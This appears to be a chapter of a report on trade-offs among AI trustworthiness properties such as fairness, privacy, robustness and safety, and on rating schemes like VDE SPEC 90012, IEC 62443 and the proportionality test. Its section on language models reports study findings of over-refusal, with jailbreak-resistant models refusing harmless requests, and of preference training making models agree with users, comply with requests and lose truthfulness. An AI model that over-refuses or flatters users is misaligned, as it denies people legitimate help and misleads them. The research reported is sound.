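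## Where improving one property worsens another

If no affordable alarm meets every limit, the hospital may only have to wait for a better product. But some limits contradict each other mathematically, so no product can ever meet them all. For other combinations of limits, no system that researchers have tested so far has met them all, but a different design might. A committee should know which situation it is in before it relaxes a limit.

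### A conflict within fairness

The clearest contradiction is between common measures of a single property, fairness. Suppose a hospital uses software to flag patients who would fall without extra help. Four quantities describe how it performs for a group of patients:

- The *base rate*, p, is the share of the group who would fall.
- The *positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who would fall.
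- The *false-negative rate* (FNR) is the share of patients who would fall that the software misses.
- The *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of patients who would not fall that it flags anyway.

These quantities depend on each other. In a group of N patients, pN would fall, and the software correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. Correct flags make up a share PPV of all flags, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false flags for each correct one. Dividing the number of false flags by the (1 − p)N patients who would not fall gives

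FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose the software has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 for both older and younger patients, but older patients fall more often. The table shows what happens with 1,000 patients in each group.

| | Older patients (p = 0.5) | Younger patients (p = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Would fall | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Flagged in total | 500 | 200 |
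| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Would not fall | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 100/500 = 0.20 | 40/800 = 0.05 |

In both age groups, a flagged patient is equally likely to fall, and the software flags the same share of the patients who would fall. But among patients who would not fall, older ones are four times as likely to be flagged as younger ones.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses this identity to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica, a news organisation, found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The tool's maker replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Both findings were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If both groups had the same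 PPV and FNR, this difference in base rates alone would make the false-positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

A tool can have equal PPVs and equal error rates of both kinds only if the groups have the same base rate or the predictions are perfect. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) restates this theorem, which is by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan. Better predictions shrink the problem. If the fall software reached a PPV of 0.98 and an FNR of 0.02, the false-positive rates would be 2% and 0.5%, a gap of 1.5 percentage points instead of 15.

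Setting different cut-offs for the two groups only moves the inequality to another measure. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the groups' base rates are 50% and 30%, and a common cut-off gives false-positive rates of 26.7% and 9.3%. Lowering the second group's cut-off raises its false-positive rate to 26.9% and brings the two false-negative rates close together. But by the identity, the second group's PPV then drops from 68.5% to about 54%, so nearly half of its flags are wrong.

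The mathematics does not show that fairness requires all these measures. In philosophy, *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against equal false-positive rates as a measure of fairness, while *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) examines whether a score has to mean the same thing in every group. Which measures fairness requires may depend on what a flag leads to. Chouldechova analyses cases where a high-risk rating leads to stricter penalties, but she notes that some tools use the rating to offer help instead. A needless flag does little harm if the patient gets an extra visit from a nurse, but it matters a great deal if the patient gets bed rails and may not get up alone.

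A panel that rates the fall software for unequal treatment could therefore give it a 1 for its equal PPVs or a 3 for its unequal false-positive rates. Improving the second rating would worsen the first, so fairness alone may need more than one rating.

### A door that must open in a fire

Safety and security can conflict even in systems without machine learning. A hospital's outside doors have to let everyone out in a fire and keep intruders out at night. If the doors have electric locks, the designer must decide whether they open or stay locked when the power fails. If they open, people can escape, but an intruder can get in by cutting the power. If they stay locked, intruders can't get in, but patients may be trapped in a fire.

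A common solution is a bar on the inside that opens the door mechanically while the outside stays locked. It works because the people who need to get out and the people who must stay out are on different sides of the door. On a ward for patients with dementia, the same bar would also let out patients who might wander into traffic. The hospital could delay the door's opening for a few seconds and sound an alarm, but in a fire those seconds might matter.

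*Conceptualizing Trustworthiness and Trust in Communications* (Fettweis, Grünberg and colleagues, 2024) describes similar conflicts in digital systems. Improving confidentiality weakens availability and vice versa, and better security often makes a system harder to use. For example, a backup of the ward robot's footage protects against loss but is one more copy that somebody could steal. A second login step keeps strangers away from the footage but slows down a nurse who needs to see whether a patient is on the floor.

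### Privacy against accuracy and fairness

*Differential privacy* limits how much the result of an analysis can reveal about any one person. For a randomised method M, any two datasets x and y that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible results, it requires that

Pr[M(x) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(y) in S] + δ.

When ε is small, including one person's record barely changes the probability of any result. The term δ is a small allowance for failure. Developers usually meet the requirement by adding random noise during training, which reduces accuracy. Some loss of accuracy is inherent in the method, but only experiments can show how large it is and whom it affects.

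In 2019, Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that private training reduces accuracy more for under-represented groups. The usual method caps how much any single example can change the model and then adds noise. Examples from these groups would often have changed the model more, so the cap removes more of what it could have learned from them. In 2023, de Oliveira and colleagues suggested that this was largely a tuning problem, because researchers had reused settings that suited ordinary training.

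Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) tested that suggestion in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, using small neural networks on six datasets, including income records, re-arrests and photographs of faces. When the private models reused the ordinary models' settings, with ε = 5, private training reduced accuracy on all six datasets and widened the accuracy gap between groups on four. Tuning the private models separately narrowed the gap on three datasets. On one of these, re-arrests, the gap was then no wider than the ordinary model's. Tuning is therefore worth doing, but it does not reliably remove the conflict. It also leaks a little information, because developers use the private data to choose the settings.

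On employment data, private training left the accuracy gap unchanged but widened the gap on two other performance measures. A developer who checked only accuracy would have concluded that privacy did not reduce fairness.

Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, looked at smaller groups, defined by a personal characteristic together with the correct prediction. They measured privacy with *membership inference*, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a person's record was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a particular illness, a successful attack would reveal a patient's diagnosis. Members of the smallest groups were the easiest to identify, so privacy was also unequal across groups.

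Differential privacy reduced most of these attacks to roughly the level of random guessing, but it sometimes made the model much less accurate. In one test on bank customers, accuracy among those whose correct prediction was favourable fell by 55 percentage points for the younger group and 43 for the older, to below 5% in both. Since there were only two possible predictions, the model must have given almost all of these customers the unfavourable one. A fairness measure that compares the two age groups may then improve, because the model now serves both almost equally badly. Suleymanov and colleagues warn that apparent fairness gains under differential privacy often reflect worse performance all round.

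Fairness can also require more personal data. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that fairer recommendations often require more detailed information about users, which increases the risk of leaks. The maker of the ward robot has the same problem, since it can't check how well the robot detects very small patients without knowing which patients are very small. But it could test the robot on volunteers instead of recording every patient's height and weight.

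### Robustness against privacy

Here, a model is robust if it still works when somebody deliberately makes small changes to its input, such as altering a few pixels. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) summarises earlier experiments that found that training a model to resist such changes makes it leak more information about its training data.

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) reports a related trade-off in face recognition. An attacker with full access to a model tries to reconstruct the faces in its training data. Among defences meant to reduce the private information in the model, each percentage-point drop in successful reconstruction went with a loss of 0.31 to 5.4 points of accuracy on manipulated images. The loss depended on the size of the manipulation, and the highest estimate is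 very uncertain (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 58.3).

Torp and colleagues' explanation is that models rely partly on patterns people cannot see. These patterns protect privacy because they help a model tell faces apart but are of little use for reconstructing a face. They are also easy to disturb. To test this explanation, the researchers trained ten networks and rewarded half for using these fragile patterns. Successful reconstruction fell from 84% to 6.5%, which is much stronger evidence of a causal link than the correlation among existing defences.

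The practical effect of this trade-off is harder to judge. At the usual strength of manipulation, all the models compared had zero accuracy, with or without a privacy defence. The trade-off appeared only for manipulations less than a tenth as large. It also did not hold for another class of defences, which obstruct the attacker's search instead of changing what the model learns in this way.

### Explanation against privacy

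A patient flagged by the fall software may want to know why, but an explanation can also help an attacker. The review *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points to explanations that display the training records that most influenced a result. If those records belong to other patients, the explanation breaches their privacy. Another type of explanation tells people what would have changed the result, for instance "with a steadier gait, you would not have been flagged". *Explanations Leak* (2026) describes how such explanations reveal the model's decision boundaries to attackers, which makes membership inference more effective.

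Shokri and colleagues first showed that explanations can reveal whether a record was in a model's training data. In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) tested 15 explanation methods for this leakage on three image datasets. To reduce it, they adjusted each method's settings or, where a method had none, limited extreme values, removed weak signals and added noise. This cut leakage by 46.5% to 95% and reduced the explanations' usefulness by no more than 3.3% on average.

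That result suggests much of the conflict came from careless default settings. However, "usefulness" here means only that an explanation stays stable when the input changes slightly, and nobody asked users whether the altered explanations still helped them. The size of the original leak also depends on how the attack was set up. When the researchers trained it on members and non-members from the same source, it identified only 0.07% to 0.52% of members at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which for some methods is no better than guessing. It did much better when the non-members came from different data, so it may have partly learned to recognise unfamiliar images.

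### Preference training and language models

Developers often train language models on people's preferences between pairs of answers. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) measured how this training affects five properties in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, an ICLR 2025 paper. They used about 100,000 comparisons, two training methods and four models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The table shows the average changes.

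| Property | What the test measured | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Recognising that an action is wrong | 31% better |
| Toxicity | Offensive text | No clear change |
| Stereotypes | Agreeing with prejudiced statements | 150% worse |
| Truthfulness | Choosing the right answer where misconceptions are common | 25% worse |
| Privacy | Revealing information that the user had asked it to protect | 12% worse |

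Li and colleagues suggest that training made the models more likely to agree with users and comply with requests, which would explain the results for stereotypes and privacy. It might also explain part of the improvement in ethics, because that test asked whether each action was wrong, and every one was. A model that had only become more likely to answer "yes" would appear both more ethical and more prejudiced. The figures show that one training method can improve some scores and worsen others, but not that improving ethical judgment has to make a model less truthful.

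*The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) found that changing the internal activity of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to make its answers more factually accurate also made it more likely to comply with harmful requests. Researchers call a related trade-off the "safety tax", which *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines as the general performance that a model "inevitably" loses through safety training.

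In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran 46 tests on 121 language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. Models that better resisted *jailbreaks*, attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safety rules, tended to refuse more harmless requests. The correlation was −0.39, so differences in one score account for only about 15% of the variation in the other. A correlation across models also can't show what would happen to a particular model if its developers made it harder to jailbreak.

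### Where the conflict disappears

In the same comparison, privacy had little relation to most other properties. The clearest link was that models that handled harmful requests well also tended to protect private information better (a correlation of 0.38). Some models combined high privacy with few needless refusals. Privacy scores fell in most model families from one generation to the next, but both privacy and the overall score rose slightly from Grok 3 to Grok 4. Deniz and colleagues conclude that better models do not have to be worse at privacy.

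Fairness and privacy can also improve together. In experiments by Suleymanov and colleagues, one method of making predictions fairer also reduced leakage from random forests, which combine many decision trees, but it did badly with single decision trees and neural networks. Demelius and colleagues found that on several datasets, the settings that made private models more accurate also narrowed the gap between groups.

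The ward robot could become both safer and fairer because its original design was worse than it needed to be on both properties. If the manufacturer added enough very small people to the training data to cut their rate of missed falls from 10.5% to everyone else's 0.5%, the overall rate would halve, from 1% to 0.5%. Safety and fairness conflict only once developers have made all such improvements.

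New methods can also ease a conflict without ending it. The training method of Torp and colleagues gave better privacy at higher accuracy than seven existing defences, but it reduced robustness. Its users can choose how much robustness to give up. When a method is said to "solve" a trade-off, it is therefore worth checking whether it worsens properties that its developers did not set out to improve.

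### What a single level cannot express

Suppose the review panel grades the ward robot 4 for safety and 3 for privacy. The manufacturer adds a second camera, which reduces missed falls but makes leaks more likely, and the grades become 3 and 4. The combined level stays the same, whether it is the highest grade (4) or the sum (7). It correctly indicates that a lot is at stake, but it does not show that the camera made patients safer and their privacy weaker.

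Another combination rule would not solve this, because a level describes one design and a trade-off is a relation between two. Comparing the levels before and after a change shows at most the net effect. For example, in tests by Deniz and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 3.8 points higher overall than GPT-4o, although its privacy score was almost 22 points lower. A 39-point gain in resisting jailbreaks more than offset that loss in the average. The net effect also depends on the weights. GPT-4o moved by up to 13 places among the top 15 models when the researchers changed the weight of each property, much as the winner in Steinle's method depends on which property users favour.

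A profile with a separate grade for each property shows the trade-off better than a single grade, but only if somebody compares the profiles from before and after a change. A reader can't tell from "safety 3, privacy 4" alone that the second camera caused the privacy grade of 4, or that removing it would bring back the missed falls.

### Does this matter if the level only sets rigour?

If a Trustworthiness Performance Level represents only rigour, it need not describe trade-offs. Engineers can record the effects of a second camera in the assurance case, and a high level might help by requiring them to retest every property after each change.

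Trade-offs therefore show that a criticality level cannot summarise a system's risks, but they don't rule out using a level only to set a standard of care. Even then, a trade-off can move harm to the property that gets the least care.

Suppose the robot's privacy and safety requirements have high levels and its equal-treatment requirement a low one. To protect privacy, the developers switch to private training, which raises the share of missed falls among very small patients from 2% to 10.5%. Everyone else's rate stays at 0.5%. The overall rate rises from 0.575% to 1%, which still meets the robot's safety target. Thorough tests confirm that the robot meets both its privacy and its safety requirements. Only the equal-treatment tests could reveal the increase among very small patients, and the robot gets few of those tests because that requirement's level is low.

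A standard could require developers to check a measure's side effects as carefully as its intended effect. A privacy measure with a high criticality level would then need equally rigorous tests of everything it might worsen, including equal treatment. The standard could keep a single level, but someone would first have to work out the likely side effects on each property.

More rigour cannot resolve a forced conflict. If a project requires equal positive predictive values and equal error rates for groups with different base rates, and its predictions are imperfect, a higher criticality level only makes the tests more likely to find the failure. Someone with the authority to change the requirements has to decide which one to give up.

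## Frameworks that keep a separate rating for each property

Conflicts between requirements are easier to settle when decision-makers can see how the system does on each property. Several frameworks therefore publish a profile of separate ratings rather than a combined score. Some profiles grade a finished product, while others grade how much protection a product needs.

### Seven scores in IEEE P8000.1

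IEEE, an engineering association that also writes standards, is developing P8000.1, a method for scoring the trustworthiness of AI systems. Its working group approved a first draft on 22 April 2026. A system can receive seven scores, one for each of these principles:

- accountability
- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
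- societal and environmental well-being

The list matches the seven requirements that an EU expert group published in 2019. Assessors can score single components or complete systems, whether or not the law classes them as high-risk.

The standard is also meant to account for dependencies between the principles. This aim appears in both IEEE's original project description, *Standard for a Method to Assess the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and its June replacement, *Standard for a Method and Criteria to Assess the Trustworthiness* (2026). Neither explains how the method will do this or mentions an overall score.

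If weak passwords let intruders into the ward robot, assessors could lower its privacy score as well as its robustness score. But a buyer who later added up the scores would then count the passwords twice. Assessors could instead leave the scores alone and note where improving one would worsen another. For a hospital considering a second camera, such a note would be more useful than an adjusted number.

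Assessors will select criteria that fit regional norms, laws and cultural values. This makes the scores more relevant locally but harder to compare, because privacy scores from two countries could be based on different criteria. IEEE also wants the method to support certification, which normally requires a pass mark, so a certification programme may need a yes-or-no rule in addition to the seven scores.

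### How VDE SPEC 90012 grades privacy

VDE SPEC 90012 (2022) shows in full how such a grade is produced. It grades five *values* from A (best) to G: transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. Each value has several *criteria*, and each criterion has *indicators*, which are mostly questions about the product. Each possible answer, called an *observable*, has a letter grade. The specification acknowledges that none of these steps follows logically from the one before, so every level required value judgments.

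Suppose an assessor grades the hospital's camera alarm for privacy and finds the following.

| Criterion | Indicator | Finding | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data processing | Does the organisation comply with EU data protection law? | Yes | A |
| Protection of personal data | How anonymous are the data? | Codes replace names, but patients remain identifiable | D |
| | Could someone extract personal data from the AI? | Nobody took measures against this during development | G |
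| | What protects the system in use against such attacks? | Risk analysis and countermeasures, but no access control | D |
| Consent and information | Does the consent process present the privacy impact assessment? | Yes, tailored to each group of users | A |
| | Can other affected people see the assessment? | Yes, tailored to each group | A |
| | Can they check and correct their data? | Yes, on request | B |
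| | Does the consent process avoid subtle pressure? | Experts checked it, but the precautions protect only users | B |

The letters count from 0 for A to 6 for G. The assessor averages the indicators within each criterion, rounds the result, and then does the same with the criteria:

- data processing: 0, or A
- protection of personal data: (3 + 6 + 3) / 3 = 4, or E
- consent and information: (0 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5, rounded to 1, or B
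- **privacy: (0 + 4 + 1) / 3 = 1.67, rounded to 2, or C**

The alarm gets the third-best of seven grades for privacy despite the worst possible grade on whether someone could extract personal data from the AI.

The specification rates the five values separately but averages the criteria within each value, so good ratings can offset bad ones. A company that broke EU data protection law would get a G for data processing. With an A on the other two criteria, its product would score (6 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 2, which is a C for privacy.

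The fairness rating combines three even less similar criteria: fairness during development, working conditions in the supply chain, and ecological sustainability. A manufacturer that ignored fairness to patients could still get a C by earning top grades on the other two, which depend on measures such as monitoring suppliers and running data centres on renewable energy.

*Anchor* indicators can override the average within a criterion. A G on a negative anchor fails the whole criterion, and an A on a positive anchor fulfils it. The privacy tables mark only one anchor, which is positive. It gives the protection criterion an A, whatever the other answers are, if the developers can justify that the data contain nothing personal. The floor sensors might qualify if nobody can tell from the movements which patient made them. But anchors do not override the average across criteria, so even a negative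 one could not prevent the lawbreaker's C.

Many of the indicators also grade what developers have done rather than how the product performs. For fairness during development, the assessor asks whether the developers have chosen a definition of fairness and suitable metrics, analysed the data for bias, and identified trade-offs with other goals. The best grades also require them to involve marginalised groups. No indicator limits the size of the gap between groups that developers measure, so the ward robot that misses very small patients' falls 21 times as often as everyone else's could still get an A on this criterion.

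### Describing a product or setting its requirements

Hallensleben (2023), who led the project behind the specification, contrasts these descriptions with explicit ethical rules, such as one that a child matters more than an old person. A product might get an A for privacy, a D for transparency and a B for fairness, and buyers could decide how much each grade matters.

The same organisation's TPL sets a requirement, whereas the letter grades describe the finished product, whatever its risk. A music app and a bedroom camera with the same safeguards therefore get the same privacy grade, although a leak from the camera would usually do far more damage.

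The two schemes could complement each other, since VDE's specification lets companies, users and public bodies set their own minimum grades. A hospital could require an A for privacy in bedrooms and accept a C in the laundry. But it would first have to judge how much is at stake in each place, because the grades do not measure this.

### Security as a vector

IEC 62443, the international series of standards for the security of industrial control systems, uses a profile of separate ratings for a single property, security. Engineers divide a system into zones and give each zone seven security levels, each from 1 to 4, which together form a *vector*. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (Braband, 2016) gives the example (4, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 2).

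| Requirement | Level in the example |
|---|---|
| Identification and authentication | 4 |
| Control over what users may do | 2 |
| System integrity | 3 |
| Data confidentiality | 1 |
| Restricted data flow | 2 |
| Timely response to events | 3 |
| Availability of resources | 2 |

Each level stands for a type of attacker. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental violations, and level 2 against deliberate attacks with simple means and few resources. Level 3 protects against attackers who use sophisticated means and know industrial systems, and level 4 against those who also have extensive resources and high motivation.

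A catalogue in the standard translates each level into specific security measures. The 4 for identification therefore leads to stricter identification, not stricter encryption. Engineers can also compare the vector they need with the one a component can support and the one the installed system achieves. If an entry falls short, they know what kind of measure is missing.

#### Why security level 3 is not SIL 3

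Braband, a railway engineer at Siemens, suspects that the security levels stop at 4 because most safety standards also have four levels. Having the same number of levels does not make the two scales equivalent. Braband (2017), in *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation*, argues that the methods behind safety levels do not carry over to security.

Safety engineers can often use statistics on random hardware failures, but targeted attacks are not random, because an attacker chooses when and where to strike. The risk can also change suddenly when somebody discovers a new vulnerability. Attackers exploit design flaws, which do not occur at a steady rate either. A safety integrity level (SIL) represents a band of tolerable failure rates, but a security level describes the attacker a system should resist, and a description such as "a skilled attacker with moderate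 resources" cannot be converted into dangerous failures per hour.

A draft of part 3-2 of the standard tried to calculate security levels anyway in 2015. It multiplied likelihood and impact, each graded from 1 to 5, to get a risk R, and treated a risk of 4 as tolerable without giving a reason. The security level was then

level = R/4 − 1/4, rounded down, with a maximum of 4.

A major but unlikely event scored 4 × 2 = 8 and led to level 1, while a moderate and possible event scored 3 × 3 = 9 and led to level 2. Braband objects that multiplication is undefined for ordinal grades like these. The formula also produces a single number, but the standard needs one for each of seven requirements. Using the same number for all seven would often be too strict, because confidentiality matters less than integrity or availability in most industrial systems. The draft failed its vote, and the committee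 had to start again.

The two scales do overlap at the bottom. Security level 1 covers accidental misuse, which safety engineers also have to consider. Railway safety standards directly cover more than half of its 41 requirements, and about another quarter are usual good practice. Braband concludes that every system with a SIL should also meet security level 1. This is a much weaker claim than saying that each SIL corresponds to the security level with the same number.

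Hollerer (2022), in *Risk Assessments Considering Safety, Security, and Their Interdependencies*, nevertheless combines security levels, SILs and a common score for software vulnerabilities in one risk calculation. There is good reason to combine them, because safety and security affect each other. An attack can disable a safety function, and opening the emergency exits can let intruders in. The calculation may help rank threats, but it does not show that level 3 means the same amount of risk on both scales.

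Levels can be hard to equate even within safety. Ladkin (2016), in *Rethinking Safety and Security/11 PCB Layout Myths*, criticises an article for treating aviation levels as equivalent to automotive ones. The aviation levels grade how critical something is to the system, while a safety integrity level (SIL) is a reliability requirement on a safety function.

#### How railways shortened the vector

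A German railway guideline from 2015 reduces the seven-part vector to four classes. Confidentiality and resource availability stay at level 1, and the other five requirements share one level. The third class, for example, is (3, 3, 3, 1, 3, 3, 1). Braband defends this by arguing that the two fixed requirements have little effect on railway safety and that the other five depend on each other.

The shortcut works because the guideline's users care only about train safety. A train stops safely if its signals fail, and few people mind if a stranger learns the position of a switch. A hospital that copied the classes would protect patients' footage only against casual snooping, even in the strictest class. Braband therefore adds a general threat analysis as a check. If it reveals risks unrelated to safety, such as a damaging data breach, these lead to additional requirements.

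### A verdict on top of separate ratings

The AI Assessment Catalog from Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, rates each property separately and then gives a final verdict. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) covers six properties: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection.

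Assessors first rate each property's *protection requirement* as low, medium or high, based on the damage that a failure could do.

| Protection requirement | Fairness | Safety and security |
|---|---|---|
| High | Wide-ranging effects on personal rights, such as automated lending or university admissions | People could be injured, or the financial damage could be very high |
| Medium | The output concerns a person but has no significant effect on their rights, as with speech recognition | No direct injury, but high financial damage |
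| Low | No sensitive personal data and no effect on anyone's rights, as with predicting machine failures | Medium financial damage at worst |

A filter for job applications might get a high requirement for fairness and a low one for safety and security. An AI system that moves goods around a warehouse might get a low requirement for fairness and a medium one for safety and security. Assessors can skip any property with a low requirement. The requirement for reliability can never be low, because a random generator could then replace the AI.

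For each remaining property, assessors analyse the risks, set objectives, choose criteria and check whether the measures meet them. Poretschkin and colleagues don't prescribe numerical minimums, because a threshold that suits one application could be too lax or too strict for another. A medium requirement leads to the same basic steps as a high one, so the boundary between low and medium matters most in this phase.

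At the end of this phase, the residual risks for each property are judged negligible, non-negligible but acceptable, or unacceptable. A *cross-dimensional assessment* then turns these judgments into a verdict.

| Residual risks | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Unacceptable for at least one property | Not trustworthy |
| Negligible for every property examined | Trustworthy |
| None unacceptable, but some not negligible | Can be trustworthy only if conflicts between properties make the remaining risks hard to avoid and the assessors can justify the chosen priorities |

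Under this rule, a system can fail the assessment because of a risk that is acceptable by itself. Suppose the ward robot's poorer detection of very small patients is rated acceptable but not negligible. The robot fails because the manufacturer could reduce this risk with better training data, without conflicting with another property. The extra risk of leaks from a second camera might be allowed, because the camera reduces missed falls.

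Reaching a verdict requires no weights or points, and a very good rating for one property cannot cancel an unacceptable one for another. But the rule gives manufacturers a reason to present every remaining risk as the result of a conflict between properties. Some apparent conflicts come from careless work. In privacy-preserving training, for example, researchers narrowed the accuracy gap between groups by choosing better settings. Assessors therefore need to know what a competent developer could have achieved.

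The rule still requires assessors to compare the properties, because they must consider each property's protection requirement when they justify a priority. If fairness and data protection both have a high requirement, the grades give assessors no basis for choosing between them. If one is high and the other medium, assessors rely on the two tables grading different kinds of damage by equivalent standards.

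### Dangerous capabilities by domain

Developers of the most advanced AI models face a similar choice when they rate dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives capabilities a separate rating in each domain, such as biology or cybersecurity. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, assigned one AI Safety Level to a whole model. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections as a precaution, because the model might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Readers could identify that concern from a rating by domain, but not from the number 3 alone.

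A single level is easier to act on for measures that protect the whole model, such as securing its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) against theft. Thieves would get all of its capabilities at once, so it makes sense to base the level of security on the most dangerous one. But filters that block particular requests have to fit the domain, since a filter for questions about biological viruses does little against hacking.

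### Choosing from profiles

VDE promotes its AI standards as a way to make requirements measurable and comparable. A profile does make products comparable on each property, but it seldom identifies the best one overall. One IEC 62443 vector is clearly stricter than another only if it is higher somewhere and lower nowhere. If somebody drew two of the 16,384 possible vectors at random, the chance that one would be at least as high as the other on every requirement is

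2 × (10/16)⁷ − (1/4)⁷ = 0.074,

or about 7%. Real products are not random, and some are simply worse than their competitors. Even so, in Steinle's tests of language models, Pareto selection never ruled out more than half of the candidates.

Buyers who have to choose one product may therefore combine the ratings themselves. Part 3-2 calculates one number, although the standard is built on seven, and the railway guideline replaces thousands of vectors with four classes. Combining ratings is especially easy with VDE SPEC 90012 because its letters already have scores from 0 to 6. A buyer who averaged the five grades would give every value the same weight, perhaps without having thought about weights.

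A publisher can keep the ratings separate, but a supervisory authority reviewing an application has to decide whether the hospital may use the alarm, so it cannot respond with only a set of separate ratings.

### Minimum thresholds

The usual answer is to set a minimum for each property, like the limits the hospital could set for its alarms, and approve every system that meets all the minimums. Manufacturers then know in advance what they have to achieve, and the authority doesn't have to pick the best system, because several can pass.

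Thresholds work well where assessors can measure performance. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes the method of the Austrian testing company TÜV AUSTRIA, which requires a precise statistical definition of where the AI will be used, minimum performance that depends on the risk, and a test on independent samples from that setting. Suppose a fall alarm is allowed to miss at most 1% of falls. An alarm that missed exactly 1% would detect all of 299 independent test falls about 5% of the time (0.99²⁹⁹ = 0.0495). Assessors therefore have good evidence that an alarm meets the limit if it detects all 299.

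No similar test shows whether a camera respects patients' dignity. The authority can set a proxy, such as requiring the hospital to delete footage within one hour, or it can require a documented review. Properties with measurable limits may therefore get strict thresholds, while the others get only a documented review.

Setting thresholds also requires the authority to compare the values with each other, which the profile avoided. If it requires at least a B for every value, it treats a B for privacy and a B for reliability as equally necessary. If it requires a B for privacy but only a C for reliability, it has decided that the two deserve different treatment.

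The effect is easiest to see when a threshold excludes a product. In the ward with 30 beds and about 55 falls a year, the camera alarm misses 1% of falls. Suppose the floor sensors miss 10% and no other alarm is available. A privacy threshold that rules out the cameras then leads to

55 × (10% − 1%) = 4.95,

or about five more unnoticed falls a year. In return, patients avoid 10,950 patient-days of filming. The authority has in effect accepted one additional unnoticed fall for every 2,200 or so patient-days without cameras. If it loosens the threshold and the hospital buys the cameras, it has accepted the opposite exchange.

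The authority could reply that it never weighed falls against filming, because patients have a right not to be filmed in bed. That right is a coherent reason for a strict limit, but the authority still has to justify the five falls to the patients who lie on the floor. It could also ask privacy experts to set one limit and safety experts the other, so that neither group has to compare the two properties. Those limits would still determine which alarms the hospital can buy, and if no alarm met both, somebody would have to make the comparison.

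## How conflicts between properties are decided in practice

Courts regularly have to decide whether a gain in safety justifies a loss of privacy, even though the two have no common unit. Many courts, including Germany's Federal Constitutional Court and the EU's Court of Justice, use the *proportionality test*. Newer procedures for AI systems are partly based on this test, although some of their designers want to keep its final step, the weighing, separate from the rating of risks.

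### The proportionality test

The test applies to a measure that interferes with a right in order to achieve a legitimate aim. If a patient challenges a hospital's decision to install the camera alarm, the court takes three steps.

1. **Suitability.** The court checks whether the measure helps to achieve the aim at all. The cameras detect falls, so they pass.
2. **Necessity.** It checks whether another measure would achieve the aim equally well with less interference. If there is one, the hospital loses and the test ends.
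3. **Balancing**, also called proportionality in the narrow sense. The court decides whether the aim is important enough to justify the interference.

The necessity step can settle a case before anyone weighs missed falls against the intrusion of filming. The floor sensors do not rule out the cameras, because they intrude less but miss 10% of falls, while the cameras miss 1%. But if a depth sensor, which measures distances instead of taking pictures, also missed only 1%, the cameras would fail the necessity step. Pareto selection follows the same logic. In its final verdict, Fraunhofer similarly excuses a remaining risk only if a conflict between properties makes it hard to avoid.

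"Equally well" still leaves some room for judgment. If the depth sensor missed 1.1% of falls, a ward with 55 falls a year would have one additional unnoticed fall about every 18 years. The sensor is strictly speaking less effective, so the hospital could insist on going to the third step. A judge who called the two equally effective would already be doing a little weighing. The same applies to a sensor that works just as well but costs ten times as much.

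### Alexy's weight formula

The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy has given the third step a formula. The idea behind it is that the more a measure damages one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. In the version from Alexy (2003), in *Balancing and Subsumption*, the weight of privacy against safety would be

weight = (I₁ × A₁ × R₁) / (I₂ × A₂ × R₂),

where the first three letters concern privacy and the others safety.

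- **I** is the interference: 1 if light, 2 if moderate, 4 if serious. For safety, it is the damage that would follow if the hospital gave up the cameras.
- **A** is the abstract weight, which is how important the principle is apart from the case.
- **R** is the reliability of the assumptions: 1 if they are certain, 1/2 if plausible and 1/4 if merely not evidently false.

A result above 1 means that privacy prevails and the cameras are disproportionate. Below 1, safety prevails. If both principles have the same abstract weight, A cancels out. The court might give a grade of "serious" to filming patients while they undress. Without the cameras, the hospital would use the floor sensors and miss about five more falls a year.

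| How the court grades the case | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The extra missed falls are moderate | 4 / 2 = 2 | Privacy prevails |
| The extra missed falls are serious | 4 / 4 = 1 | Stalemate |
| They are serious, but the evidence is only plausible | 4 / (4 × 1/2) = 2 | Privacy prevails |
| They are serious, and automatic blurring makes the filming moderate | 2 / 4 = 1/2 | Safety prevails |

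The third row gives the manufacturer a reason to test the alarm properly, because the filming is certain but its benefit depends on how many falls the cameras catch. When two rights are in a stalemate, Alexy leaves the choice to the legislature. By analogy, a hospital could choose either alarm and its decision would stand. Grading the two harms more finely would not remove the stalemate if they are on a par.

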